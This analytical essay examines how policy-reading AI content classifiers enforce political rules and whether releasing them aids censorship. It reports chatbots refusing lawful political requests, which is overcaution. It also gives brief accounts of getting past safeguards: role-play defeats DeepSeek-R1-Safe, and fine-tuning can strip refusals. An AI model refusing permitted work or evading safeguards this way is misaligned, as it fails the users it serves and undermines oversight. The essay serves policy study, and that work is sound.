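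McMahon ordered the government to rescind the termination letters but not to pay the grants immediately, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE's cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. The government appealed on 6 July 2026, and ACLS told recipients that the government still had to comply with the ruling during the appeal. The appeals court could uphold the result solely because DOGE lacked authority, without deciding whether the government was responsible for ChatGPT's classifications.

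## Which political rules these classifiers apply well, and which badly

Political rules differ in how much of the information needed to apply them is in the post. A classifier can usually detect whether a post mentions candidate X, but it often can't determine whether the post's author seeks to subvert the state.

No published test appears to compare one policy-reading classifier across several types of political rule. Most evidence comes from general-purpose models doing similar tasks, such as labelling tweets or news reports, so several estimates below are inferences.

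| Type of rule | Example | What the model needs beyond the post and the rule | Likely accuracy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named subject | Mentions candidate X | X's nicknames and other spellings | High | Inference |
| Activity | Calls people to assemble | Sometimes, whether the authorities approved the event | Fairly high | A direct test on German tweets |
| Viewpoint | Criticises the government | Who is speaking, and whether they mean it | Moderate | Tests on German tweets and Bangla news |
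| Truth | Spreads political rumours | The facts, including recent ones | Low, unless the operator supplies them | Mostly inference |
| Intention | Seeks to subvert the state | The author's purpose | Low, unless the author states it | Mostly inference |
| Coded or local reference | Mocks a leader by nickname | Current slang and local events | Low for new or obscure references | Tests on related tasks |

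### Named subjects

An operator who bans mentions of candidate X can list X's nicknames and job title in the policy. A keyword list would then catch most violations. A language model mainly helps with posts that identify X indirectly, such as "the mayor is at it again".

These classifiers are probably highly accurate here, but nobody seems to have measured it. In one counterexample, Llama Guard 2 gave the question about Goldman Sachs a low score even after its policy named the bank. A recent general-purpose model would probably do better.

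A broad subject such as "politics" is harder, because the operator has to define its limits and the model has to follow them. *Codebook LLMs* (2024), by Andrew Halterman and Katherine Keith, warns that a model given a detailed definition of "protest" may still rely on the general idea of protest it learned in training. If the gardening forum's rule covers petitions but exempts charity marches, such a model could miss the petitions and flag the marches.

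### Calls to action

GermEval 2026, a competition in classifying German text, provides the most direct test of political rules. Its tweets were posted by a right-wing extremist network from 2014 to 2016. One task is to detect tweets that urge readers to do something specific, such as attend a demonstration, join a boycott or hand out leaflets. The action doesn't have to be illegal, so the task is close to enforcing a rule against promoting assemblies.

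Another task sorts tweets by their stance towards Germany's democratic order. The four labels are "nothing", "criticism" (lawful criticism of the government or parties), "agitation" (such as announcing plans to spread banned propaganda or desecrate the flag) and "subversive" (a stated will to overthrow the government by force). A third task covers insult and defamation under German criminal law.

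*Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026*, by the winning team (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026), compares prompting a model with fine-tuning it. It uses macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for all the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. These are the scores for Mistral Medium 3.5, a general-purpose model with 128 billion parameters. The first column of scores is calculated from the label counts.

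| Task | Always choosing the commonest label | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action (2 labels) | 48 | 79 | 87 |
| Insult and defamation (2 labels) | 47 | 71 | 84 |
| Stance on the democratic order (4 labels) | 23 | 35 | 71 |

The prompted model's scores average the best three of five runs, so they slightly overstate its performance. It still recognised calls to action in real tweets fairly well, without any training on the task. Smaller models did worse. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, scored 75, and an eight-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 62. Many dedicated classifiers are about that size, though their training might make up some of the difference.

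Even with a list of approved events, a model enforcing a rule against unauthorised assemblies must distinguish posts that promote an event from posts that report one. Political scientists face this problem when they turn news reports into data using written codebooks, which resemble content policies. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tests a scheme in which a hunger strike counts as a threat when someone announces it, a protest when someone carries it out, and yielding when someone ends it.

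He and colleagues gave this task to four open-weight models with seven to nine billion parameters. Given only the names of the 15 categories, the models averaged a macro-F1 of 0.457. Short definitions raised it to 0.574, and adding examples and rules for difficult cases raised it to 0.633. An older specialised system, which determines the stage of an event through a series of separate questions, scored 0.824. An operator might get a similar benefit by asking separately whether a post mentions a march, whether the march is still to come, and whether the author urges people to attend.

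The models' answers also depended on the order of the codebook's entries, which should be irrelevant. When He and colleagues reversed that order in the fullest codebook, 21% of the labels changed, although overall accuracy stayed at about 62%. An operator who tracked only accuracy would not notice that many posts had received different verdicts. The test didn't include larger models, which may be more stable.

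### Viewpoints

To enforce a ban on criticising the government, a model has to identify the author's opinion and its target. This can be easy when the author is blunt. *Read Between the Lines* (2025) tested 28 models on the political stance of news articles in Bangla. Criticism of the government was the easiest stance to recognise, with the best model reaching an F1 of 0.83.

The models were less reliable on articles that favoured the government. Their recall often exceeded their precision, which means they tended to mislabel other articles as supportive. A ban on praising the government might therefore produce more false flags than a ban on criticising it, at least for articles like these. Sarcastic posts would probably be harder to classify than news articles under either rule.

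The German results suggest that models have more trouble separating permitted criticism from forbidden agitation. Prompted Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 35 on that task, not far above the 23 it would have got by always answering "nothing". But of about 15,900 labelled tweets, only 143 counted as agitation and 53 as subversive. Each label made up a quarter of the score, so a fairly small number of mistakes could have lowered the average a lot.

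A government that tolerates criticism but bans agitation needs a classifier that can tell the two apart. The score of 35 probably understates how well the same model would enforce a harsher ban on both, because that rule doesn't require the distinction.

A classifier's decisions may also depend on the author's apparent politics. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) found that language models can pick up partisan signals from everyday words in nonpolitical conversations. A classifier with a rule against opposition views could therefore flag a harmless post because its author sounds like an opposition supporter. No test seems to have measured how often this happens.

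### Truth and intention

Rules about truth and intention depend on information that posts rarely contain, so Zentropi left such rules out of CoPE's training. To enforce a rule against political rumours, the operator can supply the facts or switch to a rule that needs fewer of them. For example, a ministry could paste its recent statements into the policy and forbid posts that contradict them. A model could probably apply that rule fairly well, but it would flag true posts that contradict a false statement from the ministry.

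Mistral Medium 3.5's score of 71 on insult and defamation is weak evidence of how well the model judges truth. The label covers defamation, where German law distinguishes claims that the speaker can't prove from claims that the speaker knows to be false. But it also covers plain insults, which a model can recognise without checking any facts.

Classifiers can manage rules about intention when the writer of a post states the intention. The German "subversive" label works this way, since it requires an expressed will to overthrow the government. A rule against posts that secretly aim at subversion is harder to apply. Someone who wants higher wages and someone who wants the government to fall could write the same call for a general strike. Accuracy is hard even to define here, because the people who label the test posts would also be guessing.

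Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, studied a similar problem with reclaimed slurs, whose meaning depends on who is speaking and why. They used 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, assuming that its author was also a member.

Four general-purpose models and four moderation systems agreed poorly with these judgements, scoring between −0.10 and 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The community members considered about 59% of the posts reclaimed, so a system that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model beat that figure, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt. WildGuard, a fixed-category classifier, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful.

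The added definitions included an instruction to assume that the author belonged to the community, as the human judges had. This helped GPT-4o, OpenAI's moderation model and Gemma 2, but made Llama 3 and another general-purpose model perform worse. The models' explanations changed more consistently than their verdicts, because the models repeated words from the definitions whichever label they gave.

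Chance and Chang instead added a sentence to ShieldGemma's hate speech policy saying that reclaimed language is allowed. The model's F1 score for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. They attribute the gain to a general drop in flagging, not to a better understanding of the posts. But the model's estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by only 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the added sentence may also have helped the model distinguish the two slightly better.

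Most of these models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better, but even a better model can't recover information missing from its input. If ministers call protesters "hooligans" and the protesters adopt the word, a post saying "Proud hooligan, see you on Saturday" could come from a protester or a football fan. Giving the classifier the author's earlier posts would probably help, but the platform would then be judging the person as well as the post.

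### Coded and local references

People who expect moderation often disguise what they mean with coded language. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether putting a detailed taxonomy of this language in the prompt would help three models spot it in 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky. The taxonomy raised accuracy over the best alternative by 3.8 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 2.1 for DeepSeek V4 and 0.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

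These gains are small, perhaps because a taxonomy explains how people build codes but can't list the ones they haven't invented yet. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested models on coded language in Chinese online reviews, with a definition and examples in the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught the most coded reviews but had more false flags, while a small Qwen model had the highest precision. Neither test focused on political codes, which may be harder because the people who write them have more reason to hide them.

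Local knowledge matters even when nobody is hiding anything. In an older study, *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing*, Yadav, Liu and colleagues (2025) took English-language tweets from 2011 to 2020 that Twitter had withheld in Germany, France, India, Turkey or Russia, and asked models to predict which countries had censored each one.

Small models trained on past decisions scored about 93 out of 100, while models without that training, including GPT-4o, scored between 18 and 54. The latter had to guess what each country censors, so the test didn't measure how well they read a policy. The results do suggest that past decisions contain a lot of local information that a general model lacks. The trained models may also have benefited from names that recur across many censored tweets.

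In the Indian data, "MSG" referred to a religious group that attracts a lot of censorship, but the tweets about it looked like spam to anyone who didn't know this. Yadav and colleagues concluded that language models struggle with references that require regional knowledge. Even the best trained model made more mistakes on India and Russia (14% each) than on Germany (6%) or France (4%). India and Russia also had far fewer training examples, which could explain much of the difference.

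An operator can add a glossary to the policy and update it weekly, as China's standard already requires for keyword lists. That should work for coded terms the operator has noticed, but it won't fix a general lack of local context, which may have contributed to Qwen3Guard's false flags on harmless Taiwanese political prompts.

### Refusing a request and labelling a post

Liu and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether chatbots that refuse political requests would also be poor at enforcing political rules. Their experiment used 216 lawful, non-violent requests on 18 policy topics. They varied the setting, whether the user supported or opposed the government's policy, and whether the user wanted to organise other people or only express an opinion.

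This table shows how often the models refused the English requests:

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese-developed models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four US-developed models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

US-developed models were also more cautious about China, but the gap was much larger for Chinese-developed models. When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, the Chinese-developed models' gap in refusal rates between China and foreign democracies shrank from about 62 percentage points to 18. Counting evasive partial answers as refusals raised the Chinese-language gap to 32 points.

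Asking the Chinese-developed models for help with organising raised their refusal rate by 27 points, from 32.6% to 59.7%, while opposing the government raised it by 15. They even refused to help organise support for the government (53.7%) more often than to help express opposition to it (41.7%). The effect of organising varied widely between models, from 49 points for ByteDance's Doubao and 42 for Qwen to 19 for Kimi and −2 for DeepSeek.

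The researchers then asked the four Chinese-developed models to label the same requests, in Chinese, instead of carrying them out. Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek never refused to label a request. They correctly labelled 95.2% of the opinion requests as not mobilising people and 99.8% of the organising requests as mobilising them. Yet in the main experiment, these models had refused about a fifth of the requests they later labelled as not mobilising. They could evidently make the distinction, but they didn't consistently apply it when refusing requests.

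The labelling task was easy because each request stated openly whether the user wanted to organise people or write something alone. Real posts would be harder to label. The result still shows why refusal rates are a poor guide to labelling. A chatbot that refuses a request declines to produce something for the user, such as a plan for a rally, whereas labelling a post only involves reporting what it contains to whoever is doing the sorting. A model trained not to help organise protests may therefore still find posts by people who do.

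Refusals can sometimes carry over to labelling, as they did with Doubao. It refused to label 61 of the 72 items about political organising in China, counting two differently worded attempts at each request, and only one item of any other kind. An operator would quickly notice so many missing labels and could switch to another model.

*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025), a study of seven models and 3,600 politically sensitive prompts, also found that refusals vary with the task. GPT-4o refused 37% of the original prompts, but only 7% when asked only whether it could answer questions about the same topics. The researchers also ran the prompts through Llama Guard 3, which marked 44% as unsafe even though its only specifically political category covers elections. Many of these flags may have been correct, since half the prompts came from censored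 tweets, some of which contained hate speech, but they could also reflect a built-in judgement about politics.

### Why a censor may tolerate errors

Classifiers that get low F1 scores on vague rules such as "seeks to subvert" may still be useful to a censor, because F1 weights precision and recall equally and a censor may care much more about recall.

Suppose a platform receives a million posts, of which 10,000 call for protests. The operator can choose between a narrow rule with careful exceptions and a vague rule against "harming stability". These figures are invented:

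| | Narrow rule | Vague rule |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to protest removed | 8,000 | 9,500 |
| Permitted posts removed | 9,900 | 99,000 |
| Precision | 45% | 9% |
| F1 | 0.57 | 0.16 |

The vague rule is far less accurate. It misses 1,500 fewer calls to protest but removes 89,100 more permitted posts, or about 60 for each additional call it catches (89,100 / 1,500). An operator who thinks one missed call is worse than 60 wrongly removed posts would be better off with the vague rule. Most forum owners wouldn't accept that many wrongful removals, because their members would leave.

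A company under legal pressure might accept these errors. Liu and colleagues draw on legal research which finds that companies tend to remove too much as a precaution when they face penalties for leaving forbidden content up but not for removing permitted content. A post's political sensitivity may then matter more than whether it fits the rule. The officials who screened US humanities grants were similarly tolerant of error when they relied on ChatGPT's answers without defining DEI.

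Removing too much content does have drawbacks for a government. Liu and colleagues point out that authoritarian rulers often tolerate some criticism because they learn from it about corruption and failed policies, and an overly strict filter deprives them of that information. Such a filter would also remove some praise. China also requires a bank of questions that models should not refuse, which somewhat discourages excessive caution.

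Missed posts are a bigger problem for a censor, but a classifier that misses some can still be useful, because censorship can work by making information harder to find, and many people won't search for it. A censor who wants to catch more can also lower the threshold for flagging, broaden the rule or send borderline posts to human reviewers. Each option has drawbacks, but none requires a more accurate model, so poor accuracy on political rules is not a dependable safeguard against censorship.

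## Whether such classifiers are neutral, shareable safety research

Poor accuracy is unlikely to stop a censor from using these classifiers, so developers have to decide whether to publish them anyway. The argument for sharing them, even between rival states, has three premises:

1. The method is separate from the policy.
2. Each state writes its own policy.
3. Better classifiers reduce dangers that all states share, such as help with making biological weapons.

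If all three are true, sharing the method transfers safety and not politics.

Some developers make parts of this argument, though none in quite these terms. Chakrabarti and colleagues write that separating policy from training lets different communities enforce different standards with the same infrastructure. OpenAI says the developer who runs gpt-oss-safeguard always decides which policy to use.

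### Is the method separate from the policy?

The policy is separate from the model in the sense that the operator types it into the prompt. But a trained model can also have built-in judgements about what to flag. SingGuard still flagged 28% of harmful content that no rule covered, and most of Qwen3Guard's false flags in the Taiwanese test were political.

The general models that developers turn into classifiers may already have political leanings. Meta's Oversight Board, a semi-independent body that reviews the company's moderation, asked ten commercial models to criticise governments and leaders in ten countries. According to Associated Press' *AI Chatbots at Risk of Spreading Government Restrictions on Speech* (2026), the requests included pamphlets, limericks and reasons to join protests. The Russian news site The Insider reports that the models refused 14% of requests about five countries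 with liberal speech laws and 34% about five with restrictive ones. The refusal rate for China was 45%.

All the requests came from Australia, where the restrictive laws don't apply. Gemini 3 Pro still cited the law protecting Thailand's king when it declined to write a leaflet criticising him.

The Board could not determine the cause. Refusing to write a leaflet also differs from labelling one, as Liu and colleagues' experiments showed, so a classifier built from one of these models might not inherit the pattern. An operator would have to test for it.

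Supporters of sharing can reply that developers can train much of this out, which is the purpose of CoPE's contradictory examples. That argument is good for a published training method, which contains no weights and therefore no leanings about Thailand or Taiwan, but weaker for a finished model that nobody has tested with political rules added and removed.

### Who writes the policy?

A large state can write its own policy, but smaller operators often use policies that others have written. Because most platforms have no library of tested policies, ROOST hosts "policy packs", ready-made policies that anyone can give to a classifier. OpenAI contributed a set on teenage safety, and the Christchurch Call Foundation contributed one on terrorist and violent extremist content. An operator who runs SingGuard without supplying a policy gets Ant Group's policy, including its political section. Sharing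 a classifier can therefore also spread its developer's policy, because writing a new one takes work.

Who writes the rules within a state or community also matters. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that moderation is a form of community governance. A prompt contains the rules, but it leaves out how moderators discuss difficult cases, how members appeal, and how the rules change with the community's norms.

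If volunteers on a self-governing forum stopped applying the rules themselves, they would lose the knowledge of the community that they bring to each decision. They might also reword the rules so the model can apply them, or keep the prompt secret to make evasion harder. Members would then have less say over the rules and might not know what they were. On a centrally run platform, policy specialists would increasingly write rules for a model instead of for moderators and members.

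Neumann and colleagues add that a model may prioritize its developer's instructions over the operator's policy. This is less of a problem when operators run an open-weight classifier on their own hardware, because they control the whole prompt.

Their paper presents no experimental results, so the effects on volunteers are predictions. But it identifies a gap in the premise that each state writes its own policy. This is true of both a democracy and a dictatorship, although the people subject to the policy have far more influence over it in a democracy. Neumann and colleagues conclude that language models should only assist human decisions, because a model can't take responsibility for them. McMahon similarly held the officials responsible for ChatGPT's classifications of humanities grants.

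### Do states share the same dangers?

Governments share some safety goals. Few want chatbots to help strangers build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a category on Llama Guard 4's default list. OpenAI already uses its internal policy-reading model to review biology content. A classifier that better detects requests for help with these weapons could make people safer in every country.

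However, an editable policy is least useful for these dangers. A rule against explaining how to make nerve gas can be much the same in Washington and Beijing, and it changes slowly. A classifier with fixed categories could enforce it, perhaps more accurately than one that reads an editable policy. Editable policies are most useful where rules differ or change often, as political rules do.

OpenAI has found, however, that its reasoning approach does especially well when a harm is new or evolving, or when developers have too few examples to train a good classifier, as is probably the case for requests for help with biological weapons. So the safety gain is real, but it should be measured against a good fixed-category classifier rather than no classifier.

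Agreement on less extreme harms is harder to find, even when people use the same name for them. Most governments say they want to protect children online. But *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), Freedom House's latest report on internet freedom, describes a Chinese draft regulation from June 2025 listing "harmful" information that services should keep from minors. The list largely protects the Communist Party's account of its own rule and of China's place in the world.

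Huawei's DeepSeek-R1-Safe is another case in which "safety" included politics. Huawei and Zhejiang University announced this retrained version of DeepSeek's R1 chatbot in September 2025. According to Reuters, Huawei said the model was almost 100% successful at avoiding common harmful content, including politically sensitive material, toxic speech and incitement to illegal acts. The success rate fell to 40% when users disguised their requests, for example through role-play. Huawei also reported an overall security score of 83%. If a rival shared a method that raised such a score, the score alone wouldn't show whether the model had become better at withholding weapons advice or at avoiding politics.

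Blocking more content can also make people less safe. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that a filter for a model that can produce any text can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if an algorithm can decide which outputs break the policy. No such algorithm exists for some policies, such as certain rules about what a program will do when it runs. A filter that blocks everything such a policy forbids must also block infinitely many permitted outputs.

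The theorem gives no error rate, so it doesn't show that filters work badly in practice. But Amer and colleagues also argue on ethical grounds that the wrongly blocked material may include a warning or a remedy. Suppose a nurse posts about an unusual cluster of pneumonia cases and a filter removes the post as a rumour about public safety. If the cases were the start of an epidemic, the filter would have increased a danger that other countries share.

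### Serving any rule-writer is a political capability

Even if a classifier has no political leanings and every state writes its own policy, sharing it gives each government a cheaper way to enforce whatever it writes. This is an objection to the conclusion that sharing is neutral, because the power to enforce political rules is political even when no particular rule comes with it.

Chakrabarti and colleagues accept much of this. They write that CoPE's ability to enforce arbitrary policies "creates obvious risks", and mention governments that suppress information at important political moments or automatically profile activists. Roskomnadzor, Russia's communications regulator, already uses machine learning to find "unwanted" content, and the researchers warn that CoPE's efficiency and accuracy could make such systems more effective.

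They also cite a 2023 Freedom House report, which found that laws in at least 21 countries required or encouraged platforms to use machine learning to remove disfavoured political, social and religious speech. The Taipei Times (2023) reported the figure as 22. There appears to be no newer count. Freedom House's 2026 edition covers only 38 countries, after pausing coverage of 34 others, so a total from it would be hard to compare with the 2023 figure.

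By a rough calculation, CoPE-A running on one data-centre graphics processor could do the work of about 450 human reviewers. It takes less than 0.2 seconds per item, so it could check at least 432,000 posts a day, even one at a time. A person who spends 30 seconds on each post would check 960 in eight hours. Reviewers can also leak the rules or quietly pass posts they agree with, so a government that replaces them with a classifier depends less on its employees' cooperation.

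### Do open models already provide it?

The usual reply is that censors can already download general-purpose models that do the same job, so another release adds little. *Public Safety*, a page by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, similarly examines the "marginal" risks and benefits of open weights in general, meaning those that the release adds.

The reply is fairly convincing for CoPE-B. Its base model, Gemma 4, is already public, has the same architecture and can also answer in one step, so CoPE-B should be little or no faster. Zentropi measured the same average recall for both, 0.90, while precision was 0.74 for CoPE-B and 0.67 for Gemma 4. At those averages, if 1,000 posts broke a rule, each model would catch about 900, but CoPE-B would wrongly flag about 320 permitted posts and Gemma 4 about 440.

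Those 120 posts matter less to a censor who tolerates false flags than to a forum owner who doesn't want to annoy members. The gain from OpenAI's fine-tuning also looks small, since gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had an average F1 of 0.75 on Zentropi's test, compared with 0.72 for the untuned model. China has its own published classifiers, so it would gain especially little from either release.

However, OpenAI's fine-tuning also seems to have made refusals much rarer, and a model that reliably answers could be more useful to a censor than a three-point gain in F1.

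Whether the reply holds also depends on the language. Zentropi has optimised CoPE-B for US English and plans to add other languages. A classifier that worked well in Uyghur or Tibetan could add much more than five points over the general models available now. The reply can also justify a long series of releases that each add little to the last, and the general models that make CoPE-B look harmless are public because someone released them.

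### ROOST's case for permanent release

ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* (2025), its statement on gpt-oss-safeguard, argues that closed safety systems concentrate risk and keep outsiders from seeing how the systems work. It calls the model a "permanent shared resource" that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back".

A downloaded model is valuable to a small platform because it keeps working. A forum that relies on a company's online service may have to rebuild its moderation if the company raises prices or closes the service. Open weights also let outsiders look for political leanings in a model, as Chu and colleagues did with Qwen3Guard in Taiwan.

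Chakrabarti and colleagues hope that cheap classifiers will help decentralised communities, such as those on Reddit, Bluesky and Discord, set their own standards instead of adopting those of large platforms. The Human Rights Foundation similarly welcomed Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3.8 27B because individuals with suitable hardware can run and modify it themselves.

But if nobody can withdraw a model from a forum that uses it, the same is true of a government ministry. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* warns that open-weight models cannot be contained after release and that others can fine-tune them to bypass built-in safeguards. It recommends deciding how openly to release each model after a risk assessment. ROOST's case is strong for the operators it has in mind, but its statement doesn't discuss use by governments to suppress speech, so it doesn't answer the objection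 about censorship.

### What the licences forbid

Developers can try to limit misuse through a licence, and the main classifiers take different approaches.

| Model | Limits on use | What the developer can do about misuse abroad |
|---|---|---|
| CoPE-A | No surveillance | Claim a breach of the licence, if a court will hear the case |
| CoPE-B, text | Apache 2.0; surveillance only "discouraged" | Very little, since the licence permits broad use |
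| CoPE-B, images | Commercial licence required | Refuse access before handing over the weights |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Apache 2.0; gpt-oss usage policy requires obeying the law | Object to illegal use, but local law may require censorship |
| Llama Guard 4 | A long list of banned uses, which doesn't name censorship | End the licence and sue in California |

Chakrabarti and colleagues released *CoPE-A* under an OpenRAIL licence, which permits broad use with specific exceptions. They prohibit using the model for surveillance, and people must share their contact details before downloading it. According to BigScience's earlier *Open RAIL-M License*, such exceptions give the licensor a way to act against misuse.

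Chakrabarti and colleagues suggest releasing future models under licences that explicitly prohibit mass surveillance, protect privacy and let the developer restrict a model after a violation. These terms don't clearly cover censorship. A ministry that deleted posts without identifying or tracking the people who wrote them could argue that it was complying with the licence. Chakrabarti and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement is difficult, and expect the restrictions to help mainly where governments respect the rule of law.

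Five months after that paper, Zentropi released the text version of CoPE-B under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Zentropi said it wanted all AI-powered platforms to have access, and invited researchers to work on reducing the dual-use risks. It kept the version that reads images proprietary and asks applicants to state their intended use. This gives the company a chance to refuse, although applicants can lie.

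OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* says the model is intended for safety uses, but this is a recommendation, not a licence condition. OpenAI's announcement also suggests using the model to label content for purposes unrelated to safety. An OpenAI help page says the Apache licence for the gpt-oss models is subject to a usage policy. The two-sentence *Usage Policy* for gpt-oss-20b, the base model for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard, states an aim that people use OpenAI's tools "safely, responsibly, and democratically", but requires only that they comply with applicable law. A platform that used the model to remove calls to unauthorised protests would therefore comply with the policy where the law requires their removal.

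Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which applies to Llama Guard 4, is much longer. It forbids military use, espionage, harassment, and collecting sensitive information about people without a legal right to do so. It also forbids violating "others' rights", which might cover free expression, but it doesn't mention censorship or political filtering. Some of the bans are negotiable, since Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* invites government agencies, among others, to contact the company about uses the licence prohibits.

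The policy also withholds the licence for Llama 4's multimodal models from companies based in the European Union. This exclusion appears to cover Llama Guard 4, because it accepts images as input. A company running a gardening forum in Lyon might therefore have no right to use the model, although no similar exclusion applies to a ministry in Beijing.

Meta can end the licence after a breach, and the user must then delete the model. Californian law governs the licence, and Californian courts have exclusive jurisdiction. A ministry in another country could ignore their judgment and keep its copy.

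Such terms may achieve little. Pomfret and Pang (2024) report in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* that a team including researchers from China's Academy of Military Science used Llama 2 to build a tool for gathering and processing intelligence. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it had limited ways to enforce its terms because the models are public. Another Chinese paper described using Llama for "intelligence policing", to process large amounts of data and help police make decisions. Neither case involved a content classifier, and it is unclear whether the military tool ever went into service.

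A state that did respect licences could also choose a model with fewer restrictions. According to CEPA, a think tank, DeepSeek V3's licence leaves out a restriction on using AI in justice, law enforcement, immigration and asylum.

### Proposals for research that rivals can share

Two proposals from 2025 consider which safety research competing states could safely work on together. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall and colleagues ask whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a rival opportunities to do harm. They consider shared protocols promising, along with verification mechanisms, which check whether others are keeping an agreement about AI.

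The Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities from an international conference, proposes sharing work that benefits everyone and gives no competitor much of an advantage. It compares this to rival aircraft makers sharing safety information.

Neither proposal seems to treat policy-reading content filters as a separate case. Such a classifier looks fairly safe to share by their main tests, because it doesn't help anyone build a more powerful AI system and needn't reveal secrets. But these tests mostly concern harm that one state could do to another. A political filter usually puts the recipient government's own citizens most at risk, and a state that considers only its own security could easily overlook them.

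### Sharing the parts separately

A classifier project produces several parts, and some are much less useful to a censor than others, so states and developers can choose which parts to share. The ratings in this table are judgements, not measurements.

| Part | Safety gain from sharing | Usefulness for political control |
|---|---|---|
| Policies for agreed dangers | High | Low if the definitions are narrow |
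| Benchmarks | Fairly high | Low, unless they include many labelled political posts |
| Training method | Moderate | Moderate |
| Training data | Moderate | Low for weapons, high for past censorship decisions |
| Weights | High for small operators | High for governments without a good alternative |

A shared policy on biological weapons would let each state use its own classifier without having to trust a rival's model. Such a policy would also be of little use against dissidents. The main difficulty is that people might learn something dangerous from a detailed list of what to block, so governments and developers might have to share the full text privately and publish a shorter version. Policies on terrorism need more care, because a government can define terrorism to include its opponents. ROOST publishes policy packs, which at least lets outsiders see the definition.

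Weapons benchmarks would help developers find failures, though their questions may also need restricted access. The case for publishing political benchmarks is less clear. A test could remove a political rule from the policy and count the posts the classifier still flags. This would help a Taiwanese forum avoid a classifier that makes political judgements its policy doesn't call for, but a ministry could use the same test to choose a classifier that follows its censorship rules more closely. Publishing the test would help the forum more, because the ministry probably has plenty of its own censorship decisions to test with and the forum doesn't.

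Chakrabarti and colleagues have already published their training method, contradictory example training, so withholding it is no longer possible. A censor could apply it to political rules, but would need policies clear enough for independent readers to agree on. Such clarity is feasible for a ban on announcing marches but much harder for a ban on "harming stability". The method also requires engineers and labelled data, which makes it slower to misuse than a finished model but also means it offers states less immediate safety.

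CoPE's training data covers hate speech, self-harm and other conventional subjects, so it would be of limited use for political control. Records of past censorship are far more useful, because they contain the local knowledge that general models seemed to lack in Yadav and colleagues' study of withheld tweets. A dataset of posts that one government had labelled subversive would save another government with similar aims considerable work.

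Sharing a classifier's weights is the quickest way to help a platform or a censor that has no machine learning staff. The benefit to either is probably small in a rival country such as China, which has its own models.

### Narrower classifiers

A developer could instead share a classifier that detects only agreed dangers, such as help with chemical and biological weapons. Its categories would be fixed, so a ministry couldn't use it against protesters just by editing the prompt. A censor could retrain it, and Chu and colleagues needed only about a thousand prompts to adapt Llama Guard 3 to Taiwan. But a censor could do the same with any open model, so sharing this one would add very little to what censors can already do.

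This option fits the argument for sharing best, but it gives up the distinctive feature of policy-reading classifiers. The gardening forum couldn't use it to ban politics, and developers would have to retrain it when a new danger appeared. Rival states would also need to agree on the categories and check the model for hidden weaknesses, such as a phrase that always produces a "safe" verdict.

A policy-reading classifier could also be designed to reject certain policies. It might accept the forum's rule, "No politics", but refuse the state's rule against promoting unauthorised assemblies. However, both rules require the same operation, and an operator can disguise a rule's purpose. A ministry could ask for "posts that give the time and place of a public gathering", and so could someone compiling an events calendar.

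Rejecting policies would also block legitimate operators. Suppose 1,000 operators submit political policies and 20 of them are censors. If the model rejects 90% of the censors' policies and 10% of the others, it blocks 18 censors and 98 legitimate operators, who might include researchers studying extremist posts or testing classifiers for political bias. These figures are invented, but legitimate operators could easily outnumber censors by this much. The 18 censors could also reword and resubmit their policies.

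The developer would also have to decide which political rules are acceptable, so the classifier would no longer be neutral in the sense of having no built-in judgements. Many people would accept that in exchange for less censorship. If the weights are open, however, a capable censor could fine-tune the refusals away, while a small forum whose rules the model wrongly refused to enforce might not know how.

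Refusals would be harder to remove if the developer hosted the classifier and kept the weights. The developer could also review an operator's use over time and close the account, as OpenAI did with the users who asked ChatGPT for help with monitoring tools. But operators would have to send their members' posts to the developer and would lose the permanence that ROOST values. A rival government is unlikely to send its citizens' posts to a foreign company, so a hosted service would mainly restrain operators who can't run a model themselves.
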